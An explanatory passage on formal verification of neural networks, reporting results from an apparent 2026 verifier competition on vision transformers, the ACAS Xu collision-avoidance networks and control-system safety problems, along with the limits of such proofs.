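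Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished program, gave 955 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

The organisers can check a reported error by running the network, but they often have no independent way to check a proof. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample to ACT's results, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

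### Proofs about whole regions

For some small networks, a proof can cover a whole region of input space instead of a small ball around one example. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs describing the aircraft's situation and select one of five pieces of advice. A property might require that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property specifies the acceptable answers for every input in the region, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that the network is right about a particular example.

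The competition uses ten such properties and 45 networks, which give 186 problems. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per problem and left some unsolved. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The 47 violations they found are as useful as the 139 proofs, because each shows developers a specific situation in which a network breaks a rule.

This approach doesn't extend easily to photographs. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out every image of a frog, and a network that classifies photographs has thousands of inputs instead of five.

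Verifiers can also check how a controller behaves over time. In the competition's "cersyve" problems, which involve control systems with two to six state variables, verifiers must determine whether a system that starts in a safe state will always remain in one. A proof has to cover every state within fixed limits. Several programs solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding violations in six. The designers made these checks possible by adding the equations for the system's motion to the network, so the guarantee holds for a real machine only if those equations describe it accurately.
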